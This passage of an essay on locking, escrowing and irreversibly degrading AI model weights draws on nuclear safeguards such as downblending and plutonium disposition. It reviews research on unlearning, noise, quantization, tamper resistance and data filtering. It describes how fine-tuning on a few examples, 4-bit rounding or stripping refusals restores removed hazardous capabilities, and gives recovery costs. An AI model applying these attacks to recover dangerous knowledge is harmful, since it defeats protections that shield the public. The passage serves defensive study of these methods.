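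Developers rarely rate their own security on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 under its own scheme, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. It said these measures should stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. That is close to RAND's level 3, except that level 3 also covers insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels in its recommendations, which are level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research and level 2 for one that could give serious help with biological weapons.

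In 2026, level 5 was still a goal. Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March so that developers could reach it by 2028 or 2029, and they stressed that secure buildings and chips take years to prepare. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, although this doesn't commit either company to the standard.

All five levels measure how well a developer can keep its weights from other people. The draft standard requires two approved employees to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, and cryptography can enforce this by splitting a key between them. That stops an employee from acting alone, but if both work for the same company, management can still open the model at any time. A lock like the one Mistral, the ministry and the institute might use needs at least one essential part of the key to be held outside the company.

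### Handing over a copy or proving possession

One way to give outsiders a say is escrow, in which a neutral third party keeps a copy of the weights and releases it only under agreed conditions. Software companies have long done this with source code, so that customers can maintain a program if its maker goes bankrupt. An escrowed model would survive its developer's bankruptcy, or an attempt by the developer to destroy it. However, escrow gives attackers another copy, another building and another group of employees to target.

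Alternatively, the developer could keep the file, as Anthropic has promised to do with the models it has released, and regularly prove that it still has it. The random-number test for a frozen file requires the inspector to have a reference copy, but a "proof of retrievability" does not.

In one version, the developer divides the encrypted file into small blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it registers publicly. Later, the inspector names some blocks at random, and the developer sends them with the few neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the registered one. If 1% of the file were missing, a test of 460 random blocks would reveal it 99% of the time. With blocks of 4 kilobytes, the developer would send about 2 MB for Kimi K3. Because the blocks are encrypted, the inspector would learn nothing about the weights.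 The sample would probably miss a very small loss, so practical schemes add redundant data from which the developer can reconstruct a few damaged blocks.

The proof shows that the developer still has the registered file, but not that the file was ever a working model. A company could register a terabyte of zeros. To prevent this, an auditor would have to run the model before encryption and watch the registration. The proof also doesn't rule out a second copy, which is a separate and harder problem.

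The best way to lock weights is probably to leave the encrypted file with the developer and put only shares of the key in escrow. This creates no new copy of the weights, and the developer can't read the file alone. The developer could still destroy the file, but regular proofs that it still has the file would soon reveal that. If the file has to survive even a hostile developer, a second encrypted copy elsewhere is worth the added risk, provided none of the people guarding it can assemble the key.

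### Seals, pairs of officers and coded weapons

Several devices and rules together do the job of a lock on nuclear material. IAEA inspectors rely on seals and cameras, as they did at Yongbyon. The traditional metal seal has random marks on its inner surface. Inspectors photograph the marks before attaching the seal and check them against the photographs when they remove it, so a thief can't simply fit a replacement.

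When a seal breaks, inspectors can measure the material again. If all the plutonium is still there, the break may have been an accident. No such check can show whether someone has copied a file, so a lock on weights has to prevent unauthorised opening, whereas the IAEA can often rely on detecting it.

Prevention is more common around finished weapons. The US military's two-person rule bars anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon and requires two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise if the other does something wrong. In missile control centres, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

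Coded locks inside the weapons go further, because the people holding a weapon can't arm it without a code kept by higher command. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed in Europe, which allied forces, or anyone who overran a base, might otherwise have been able to use. Model locking would work similarly, with the weights in the developer's data centre and the key elsewhere. But unlike opening a bomb's lock, which makes only one bomb usable, a single careless opening of a model can produce any number of unlocked copies.

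Even a good lock depends on the people who operate it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that until 1977 the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros, so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force denies this. A developer under commercial pressure would have a similar motive to make unlocking the weights quick and routine, for instance by getting the other key holders to approve requests automatically.

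### What stays outside the lock

A lock has no effect on copies made earlier. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, which were on public file-sharing networks within about a week. In January 2024, a Mistral model appeared online, and the company blamed an employee of a customer with early access. According to RAND's study, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is publicly available.

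Competitors can also imitate a model without getting its weights, through a method called distillation. They send the model many questions, collect the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. The resulting model has different weights and may be weaker, especially on subjects the questions did not cover. But it can have much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost of developing it independently.

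In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of doing this on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, with over 13 million coming from MiniMax and about 3.4 million from Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 later that year. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the matter, and its figures don't show how much the other companies' models improved as a result.

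Thiergart and colleagues therefore list a model's outputs among the things a developer must protect. A cap designed to keep the weights in wouldn't protect the outputs. If the answers in the Claude case averaged 5 kilobytes, all 16 million would total 80 GB, about a twentieth of the size of Kimi K3. A line of 1 megabit per second would carry them in just over a week. Shutting down the model prevents new questions, but competitors keep the answers they have already collected.

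## What "irreversible" means: the cost of undoing the change

A developer can restart a frozen model in minutes, and key holders can reopen a locked one whenever they agree to. Governments that want a more lasting result tend to ask for an "irreversible" one. Nuclear negotiators have argued over that word since the 1990s, when the United States and Russia had to decide what to do with uranium and plutonium from thousands of dismantled warheads. Splitting the atoms was the only method that nobody could undo. The other methods differed in how much it would cost to recover the material. The useful question about damaged or erased model weights is likewise how much it would cost to get them back.

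### Diluting uranium

The simplest way to make HEU useless for a bomb is downblending. Operators convert the metal into uranium hexafluoride, which turns into a gas when warmed, and mix it with the same gas at a lower enrichment. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so no ordinary chemical process can separate them. Anyone who wants the HEU back has to enrich the mixture.

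Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The calculation starts from a "value function", which assigns a number to each kilogram of uranium according to x, the share of uranium-235 in it:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture and rises as the uranium gets purer in either direction. An enrichment plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns out P kilograms of product and T kilograms of depleted waste, known as tails. If f, p and t are their shares of uranium-235, the separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in:

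SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

Since no uranium is lost during enrichment, F = P (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P. According to MIT course notes, the cost of an enrichment job is directly proportional to the result.

Making 1 kg of 90% HEU from natural uranium, with 0.711% uranium-235 in the feed and 0.25% in the tails, takes 0.8975 / 0.00461 = 194.7 kg of feed and leaves 193.7 kg of tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.959 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the separative work is 1.758 + 193.7 × 5.959 − 194.7 × 4.869, or about 208 units.

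Now suppose the owner mixes that kilogram with 19.8 kg of natural uranium, producing 20.8 kg of LEU at 5%. To undo the mixing, a plant would separate the 20.8 kg into 1 kg at 90% and 19.8 kg of natural uranium as tails. The value of 5% uranium is 2.650, so the work is 1.758 + 19.8 × 4.869 − 20.8 × 2.650, or about 43 units. Downblending therefore destroys only about a fifth of the original work, and the other 165 units, or 79%, remain in the LEU.

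This is because enrichment mostly consists of removing uranium-238. By the time the plant has reduced 194.7 kg of natural uranium to 20.8 kg of LEU, it has removed nearly nine tenths of the mass, even though 5% looks much closer to 0.7% than to 90%.

The exact share depends on the assumptions. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by the physicist Holdren, assumes a product of 93% and tails of 0.3% at every stage. It gets 202 units of work from natural uranium and 58 from 5% LEU, so the LEU keeps 71% of the work. The plant in his calculation extracts more of the uranium-235 from the LEU, which takes extra work.

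### What protects diluted uranium

NNSA, the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons and their materials, has stated that downblended uranium "can no longer be used for nuclear weapons". That is true of the low-enriched uranium as it stands, but a state with centrifuges could enrich it again for use in weapons.

The IAEA's significant quantity corresponds to 27.8 kg of 90% HEU. Making that much from 5% LEU would take about 580 kg of LEU and 1,200 separative work units. Holdren puts the output of a modern commercial centrifuge at 50 units a year, so 24 centrifuges could do it in a year. He estimates the electricity at $10 to $15 per unit, or at most $18,000 in total. Before the United States bombed them in June 2025, Iran's plants could in theory have done it in about a week, based on the low end of his estimate of their capacity.

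The main obstacle is that the state needs an enrichment plant and has to use it without being caught. States under IAEA inspection must declare their nuclear material and where they keep it. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of plants and keep them under surveillance (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). A government that re-enriched its reactor fuel would have to remove several hundred kilograms of LEU from the accounts and either misuse a plant that inspectors visit or build a secret one.

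Secret plants are the weak point. Baker notes that the older inspection system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although those weapons programmes all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. After Iraq came close, governments considerably strengthened the system. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger version, though only some states accepted it at first. Dilution is worth having because a government must then take an observable industrial step before it can build a bomb, even if that step is fairly cheap.

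### The purchase of 500 tonnes

The largest downblending programme began in February 1993, when the United States agreed to buy uranium downblended from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons HEU over twenty years. World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* equates this amount of HEU with 20,000 warheads and puts the resulting LEU at 15,259 tonnes, about thirty times the weight of the HEU. Russian plants blended the uranium, and Americans monitored the conversion of about 30 tonnes of HEU a year. The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013.

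American power companies bought the uranium because it still contained most of the enrichment work. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013), the uranium supplied about a third of the enrichment services that US reactor fuel required over the life of the programme. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) reports that the fuel generated 10% of the country's electricity.

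For Russia, the sale was much harder to reverse than the dilution, because the LEU went abroad and reactors then split much of its uranium-235. To replace 500 tonnes of 90% HEU, Russia would need 97,000 tonnes of natural uranium and about 104 million units of separative work, which is nearly four years' output from all its enrichment plants. If Russia had kept the LEU, enriching it back to 90% would have taken a fifth of that work.

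### Plutonium: burning or diluting

Plutonium can't be downblended in the same way, because there is no plentiful, harmless form of plutonium to mix it with. An owner can mix it with another substance, but a chemist can separate the two. The alternative is to use it as reactor fuel, which splits some of the atoms, changes the mix of isotopes in the rest, and leaves the remaining plutonium inside intensely radioactive waste.

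In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed the "spent fuel standard", which meant making surplus weapons plutonium about as hard to recover as the plutonium in used fuel from power stations. The Academy reasoned that going further would achieve little, because the world already had far more plutonium in used fuel than in surplus warheads, and someone who wanted a bomb could use that instead.

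In an agreement signed in 2000 and amended in 2010, the United States and Russia each committed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. The combined 68 tonnes would be enough for about 17,000 weapons, according to US officials cited by The Moscow Times (2025). That is about 4 kg per weapon, half the IAEA's significant quantity. Both countries chose to use the plutonium as reactor fuel, and the United States began building a plant in South Carolina to turn its share into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium.

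The Energy Department estimated that the plant would cost $51 billion over the life of the project, three times the original figure, compared with $17 billion for diluting the plutonium and burying it (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2016). The Obama administration chose dilution. Workers would mix the plutonium with an inert material, pack it in containers and store it in a salt formation about 650 metres under the New Mexico desert.

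President Putin objected in April 2016 that this preserved a "breakout potential", since the United States could dig up the plutonium and purify it for weapons (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Russia raises concerns about changes in U.S. plutonium disposition plan*, 2016). *Dealing with Russia's concerns about the isotopics of disposed plutonium* (Lyman and von Hippel, 2016) quotes a spokesman for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, who said that only a change in the isotopes was irreversible and that "any chemical method is reversible". The Energy Department replied that retrieval would take too much technical effort and money, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement*.

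Rosatom was right about the chemistry but claimed too much for its own method. Plutonium from used reactor fuel makes a less convenient weapon, but the US government has long held that a capable designer could build one from it. Extracting it is also a chemical process, and the main obstacle is the fuel's radiation. Once the fuel has cooled for a few decades, most of that radiation halves about every thirty years, so about a tenth is left after another century.

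The two governments were also worried about different people. The US was concerned about terrorists, who would find it almost impossible to get at plutonium in a guarded mine and purify it. Russia was concerned about the US government, which owns the mine and employs the chemists, and so could recover the plutonium far more cheaply. A figure for the cost of reversal is therefore meaningless unless it is clear who would do the reversing. The same applies to weights, because the developer usually knows much more about rebuilding its model than a thief does.

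Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) attributes the suspension largely to the change of method, though Physics Today lists other grievances in the Kremlin's statement, including sanctions and a build-up of NATO forces. On 27 October 2025, Putin signed a law formally ending Russia's participation, although the agreement had never entered into force because Russia never officially published its 2011 ratification law. IPFM thinks that a 2016 decree by Putin forbidding any military use of the 34 tonnes probably still applies, but if so, another decree could lift that ban.

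The United States has since changed its plan again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to dilution, except where the government had obligations to South Carolina. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026) announced negotiations with five companies that might turn nearly 20 tonnes of plutonium into reactor fuel. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE selects five companies to negotiate receipt of surplus U.S. plutonium* lists 4.4 tonnes of metal and 15.3 tonnes of oxide. Burning the plutonium in reactors would change its isotopic mix, as Russia had wanted. But private companies would first receive weapons-grade plutonium, and Clarke's *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* (2026) reports that three Democratic members of Congress consider this a serious proliferation risk. A quarter of a century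 after the signing, the two countries have neither an agreement in place nor a shared method of disposal.

### When inspectors stop looking

The IAEA has to settle what counts as irreversible because it must decide when to stop inspecting nuclear waste. Its standard agreement with states ends inspection once material is used up, too dilute to matter or "practicably irrecoverable". After that, a state with only the standard agreement no longer has to report the material.

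*Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, by Hogue, Moran and colleagues, describes how experts have tried to turn the phrase into numbers. In the 1990s, experts compared the effort of recovering material from waste with the effort of producing it from uranium ore, using cost as a measure of effort. In 2016, an expert meeting recommended a stricter rule for plutonium and enriched uranium, under which recovery from waste should take ten times the effort of production from ore. Moran had earlier suggested a similar margin, to deter secret recovery, in *Concentration Criteria for the Termination of International Safeguards on Nuclear Material Discards*.

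Hogue and colleagues divide recovery into five steps: unpacking, crushing, dissolving, purifying and converting to oxide. Ore with 1,000 grams of uranium per tonne scores 100 on each step. Waste in a ceramic scores 200 for unpacking and 250 for crushing, and the same as ore for the rest. Where there are several ways to do a step, they take the easiest. The highest concentration at which inspection may end is then

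T = c × W × Σ (kₚ × Eₚ × Hₚ × Vₚ)

E is the score for each step p, and k weights the steps against one another. H allows for the shielding that workers need against radiation, and V for changes in the volume of material. W is the significant quantity, and the constant c scales the formula to give 1,000 grams per tonne for ore. The significant quantity is 10,000 kg for natural uranium and 8 kg for plutonium, so the limit for plutonium in waste as easy to process as ore would be only 0.8 grams per tonne.

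The scores are expert judgements, as Hogue and colleagues admit, and their formula does not yet include the tenfold margin. But the approach is sound because it depends on how the cost of recovering plutonium from waste compares with the cost of making it from ore, rather than on whether recovery is possible. It works because inspectors also monitor production from ore. If anyone could make plutonium that way cheaply and unobserved, the difficulty of recovering it from waste would hardly matter.

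### Recovery cost for weights

The same comparison gives a measure for AI models. Recovery cost is the cost of restoring a lost capability as a share of the cost of building it from the start:

recovery cost = cost of restoring the capability / cost of building it from the start

By this measure, HEU diluted to 5% has a recovery cost of 43 / 208, or about 21%, counting only enrichment work. The experts' rule for plutonium waste requires 1,000%. Freezing a model has a recovery cost close to zero, and so does locking one if the key holders cooperate. For a degraded model, the numerator is the further training needed to restore the ability, which researchers have measured in several experiments.

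The definition refers to the capability, not the file. If a developer erased its weights and trained again with the same data and program, it would probably get different numbers, because training involves random choices and the chips round their results slightly differently. But if the new model could break into the same computers, the capability would have been recovered. As in the IAEA's formula, the numerator should be the cost of the cheapest available route. If an equally capable open-weight model exists, that route is a download, and the recovery cost is practically zero whatever the developer did to its own file.

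Suppose Mistral had erased every copy of Mistral Large 4 before publishing it. Suppose also the model had cost €200 million to build, with €60 million for the final training run and the rest for data, staff, experiments and failed attempts. These figures are invented, but the way the total is divided affects the cost of undoing the erasure.

If Mistral kept its data, code and notes, it would not have to repeat the experiments, because it would know which settings worked. It could run the final training again for €60 million, a recovery cost of 30% of the original investment. If a checkpoint from nine tenths of the way through the run also survived, Mistral would have to repeat only the last tenth, for €6 million, or 3%.

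If Mistral had lost the data and code as well, it would have to collect and clean the text again, rewrite its programs and rediscover many settings by trial and error. The cost would approach the full €200 million, but would probably stay below it as long as the same engineers worked there, since they would remember which approaches had failed. If the staff had left too, the recovery cost could exceed 100% of the original, because a new team might make mistakes that the old one had avoided.

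Something similar happened to the US nuclear weapons programme in the 2000s, when it needed more of a secret material code-named Fogbank for its W76 warheads. It had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and most of the people who knew had retired or left. Engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars on the problem. Even after they had rebuilt the process, the product was not right at first, because the modern process removed an impurity that the old one had left in and the warhead needed.

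So a well-organised developer ordered to erase only the weights could recreate them fairly cheaply, while a thief who had only the file would have to start from the beginning if they lost it.

### A benchmark that keeps falling

The denominator in this measure changes over time because better training methods reduce the computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, it drops to a tenth after 12 × ln 10 / ln g months, which is about 25 months for g = 3 and about 7 months for g = 60.

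In the Mistral example, the €60 million training run would cost €6 million by then, even if chips had not become cheaper. A group with a budget B can afford a run that now costs C after ln(C/B) / ln g years. With €1 million, it would have to wait between one year and about three years and nine months. It might take longer in practice, because it would also need suitable data and knowledge of the new methods, many of which companies keep secret. The estimates of g differ by a factor of twenty, and it would be unwise to plan on the slowest.

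Uranium enrichment has also become more energy-efficient, but much more slowly. The gaseous diffusion plants of the Cold War used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit, and Holdren gives 100 to 150 for modern centrifuges, a 16- to 24-fold reduction over several decades. Producing a kilogram of 90% HEU from natural uranium still takes 208 separative work units, whereas the amount of computation needed in AI keeps falling.

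Stating recovery cost only as a percentage of the cost of training from scratch can also mislead, because training from scratch gets cheaper. Suppose restoring a degraded model costs €600,000 and training an equally capable one from scratch costs €60 million. The recovery cost is 1%. If training from scratch later falls to €6 million, the recovery cost becomes 10%. The degradation then looks ten times more durable, even though an attacker can still restore the model for €600,000 and can also train a new one for a tenth of the earlier price. A useful statement of recovery cost therefore includes the actual sum, the date and the kind of actor it applies to.

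For the same reason, a judgement that a model is "practicably irrecoverable" would need renewing every year or so, whereas the IAEA can make that judgement about waste once and then stop checking. The fall would slow only if governments restricted research into better training methods, and Barnett thinks some such restriction would be needed to hold back AI for more than a few months. He rates continued progress in these methods as almost impossible to reverse, because researchers can't unlearn a technique that works.

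## Degrading: ways of removing capability and how well they hold

Developers can use several methods to degrade a model, as Mistral might to remove Large 4's hacking skills. Researchers test these methods by trying to train the lost ability back in, and they have usually succeeded sooner when the method took less compute.

### Hiding an ability and removing it

A model may fail to answer a question because its weights no longer contain the answer, or because further training has suppressed an answer they still contain. Someone who reads only the model's replies cannot tell which has happened.

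Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what real removal would mean. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a developer has removed the answer, the weights should look just as they would if the other year were correct, apart from random variation in training. In symbols:

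I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the weights, U for the removal method and Y for the answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Researchers test whether an ability is still in the weights by training the degraded model a little further and seeing how quickly the ability returns. If the degraded model regains it much faster than a model that never had it could learn it, most of the ability was still there. They use this indirect test because a direct check would mean training a large model many times with different answers.

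Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's outputs can be a misleading test of whether a capability has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave practically the same outputs, even on Korean text. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model regained the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the English-only model, also gave practically the same outputs, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had imitated.

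Refusals also hide a model's capabilities without removing them. People can now strip refusals from open-weight models in a few minutes, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

### Noise, pruning and rounding

The bluntest way to damage a model is to mix random numbers into its weights. Lee and colleagues use this formula:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

N is a random number drawn for each weight, β sets the size of the noise, and α runs from 0 to 1. The weights are unchanged at α = 0 and entirely replaced by noise at α = 1. Values in between damage all of the model's abilities, from grammar to chemistry, because the noise does not target any particular one. The developer then has to repair the model with more training, and Lee and colleagues found that this generally took longer at higher values of α.

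Anyone who knows the random numbers can subtract them. With α = 0.5, a weight of 0.30 and noise of 0.10 give 0.20. Someone who knows the noise can subtract half of it, 0.05, and recover the original weight: (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.30. Programs usually generate random numbers from a short starting value, so a developer that kept those few bytes could restore the model almost exactly, as long as α was below 1. An inspector would therefore have to supply the noise or watch the developer generate it.

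Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. Developers use it to make models smaller, and researchers have also tried using it to remove an unwanted ability by cutting the weights that contribute most to it. Because knowledge is spread across many weights, cutting only a few leaves much of it in place, and cutting more damages the model's other abilities. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list pruning among the methods researchers have tried on finished models. As far as they know, in tests by outsiders, even the best of these methods has withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training, each step being one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

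Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored with fewer digits. The lost digits can't be recovered from the file, because many different originals round to the same number. But a model can work without most of them, as Kimi K3 does at four bits per weight. Much coarser rounding damages useful and dangerous abilities together, as noise does.

### Unlearning and the findings of 2024

Machine unlearning is meant to be more selective. The developer collects a "forget set" of texts about the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of texts about everything the model should still know. It then trains the model to do worse on the first and as well as before on the second. In the simplest version, the developer minimises

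L = −L(forget) + c × L(retain)

where each L on the right is the model's prediction error on that set. The minus sign turns ordinary training round, so that the error on the forget set grows. The constant c decides how strongly the developer protects useful ability. A widely used alternative called RMU scrambles the signals that hazardous texts produce inside the model, while holding the signals from harmless texts steady.

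Removing a capability can severely damage the rest of the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a benchmark in which reversed training without the second term destroyed nearly all of a model's useful performance. With the term, the loss was 18%. Other methods leave the weights alone and filter the model's inputs or outputs, or adjust its internal signals as it runs. *K-Bench* (2026), a comparison of thirteen methods, notes that these preserve general ability but may leave the knowledge intact. They don't protect against someone who has the weights file, because that person can run the model without them.

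In 2024, three groups tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. They compared RMU with NPO, which trains the model to rate unwanted answers as unlikely, and with ordinary refusal training. They then trained each model on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous questions.

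| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | The same, after ten unrelated examples | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | not applicable | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

RMU lowered the model's general-knowledge score by only one point, but training on ten examples restored 92% of the accuracy it had removed. NPO was more durable, with 66% restored, but it lowered the general-knowledge score by six points. By this measure, RMU was less durable than refusal training, which is not claimed to remove any capability. After training on a thousand unrelated examples, all three protections had failed completely.

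A test that retrains a model after unlearning must avoid teaching it the missing facts again. Łucki and colleagues used unrelated examples for the retraining, while Deeb and Roger split the facts. Deeb and Roger unlearned five groups of 157 facts each, such as the years of historical events, mostly in Meta's Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the first four groups did not help in guessing the fifth, so any accuracy above chance had to come from knowledge still in the weights. The unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This figure covers only methods that had lowered accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%, since developers would not want to use the others.

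Deeb and Roger also found that facts a model had learned in a late, separate round of training were easier to unlearn than facts from its main training. Researchers who test an unlearning method on newly taught, invented facts may therefore overestimate how well it works.

Zhang and colleagues reversed unlearning without any training at all, by rounding. Rounding to N bits replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

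Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With four bits, the step is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3, and the change disappears. With eight bits, the step is 0.00625, and the values round to about 0.319 and 0.338, so they remain different.

Developers keep the changes small to protect useful ability, which is why rounding the model's weights erases so many of them. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models that had gone through this kind of unlearning retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after rounding to four bits. People often round models to save memory, so a customer could undo the unlearning accidentally. Zhang and colleagues also tried making larger changes only in the parts of the model most involved with the unwanted material.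 This helped, but the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

Later work has not overturned these results. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) still describes current unlearning methods as fragile, and Casper and colleagues suggest that methods applied after training may have a fundamental limit.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Further training can undo unlearning, so a developer can try to make the model resist it. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who trains the model to recover the removed ability, and adjusts the weights so that the attempt fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented one such method, TAR, as the first to withstand the paper's own demanding tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparisons, partly because two later studies had found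 that it resisted further training poorly and made models less fluent and less capable in other subjects.

TAR is typical of the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but Casper and colleagues point out that outside testers break them far sooner. One likely reason is that each team trains its model against a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can use others.

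In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to settle such disputes with a common test. They subjected 21 open models to nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened, one of them with TAR. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (no useful help) to 1, and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 under its worst attack.

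These scores measure whether a model will comply, and are weak evidence of whether it has dangerous knowledge. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on hardened refusals, but they don't show how a model that never learned the material would fare.

### Distilling into a new model

Lee and colleagues' third model, which had random starting weights, suggests a way to get such a model from an existing one. The developer first suppresses the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning, then distils the result by training a fresh model to imitate it. The fresh model learns only what the teacher's outputs reveal, so the hidden knowledge stays in the teacher's weights, which the developer must then erase.

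In tests on Korean text and on multiplication and division, the students relearned the missing skill much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model that had never seen the material. Students were less resistant to relearning when unlearning had worked poorly on their teacher.

Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues tried a compromise. They added noise to the suppressed model, then repaired it by training it to imitate the undamaged version. More noise gave more resistance but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas perfect filtering requires a decision about every document.

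These were toy models with about 100 million weights. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with roughly 2 billion, the method again slowed the return of hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. But the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. A large developer could use far more, but none has published a test of whether that would reduce the drop in score.

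Many developers already distil their large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The smaller model is weaker overall. If the developer makes the large model unlearn the dangerous material before distilling it, the smaller one may also lack the dangerous ability, with little added cost.

### Retraining on filtered data

The most thorough method is to retrain the model from scratch without the dangerous data. As with distillation, the developer must then erase the original weights.

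O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Before training some of the models, they searched the data for terms connected with biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two such terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version passed suspect documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which kept about half of them. The classifier added less than 1% to the training computation.

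The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the harder of two hazardous-biology tests, which does not show the model the possible answers side by side, they scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on scientific texts about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and report substantial resistance throughout. Circuit breaking, the best of the other methods, scrambles a finished model's internal signals much as RMU does. It failed more than ten times sooner, and even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles reversed its effect.

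The recovery cost follows from the two amounts of text. Processing a token takes about the same computation in the attack as in the original training, so the attack's share is

305 million / 550 billion = 0.00055, or about 0.055%

This is a lower bound, because the experiment ended before the attack succeeded. The true figure for this kind of attack could be 0.1% or 10%. Re-enriching HEU that has been diluted to 5% takes about 21% of the original enrichment work, and an attack on the same relative scale would take 115 billion tokens. The bound also applies only to the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and they expect others could recover more capability.

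An attacker would spend less on computation than on good training texts, which are harder to obtain. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a suitable collection of texts.

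That is a lot compared with the cost of their model. The original training took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about 16,000 hours for this, which would cost just under $50,000 at the same hourly price. Recovery could therefore cost close to 100% of what it cost to train this small model, with nearly all the money going to data. But if the same texts were enough for a model whose final training run cost €60 million, as in the Mistral example, €50,000 spent on them would be less than 0.1% of that cost. Once someone has published such a collection, later attackers can use it for free.

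Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. This weakness matters less if the information is easy to find, because the user could have read it without a model. It is more serious if the model can connect scattered findings that the user would not have understood.

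### Filtering word by word, and larger models

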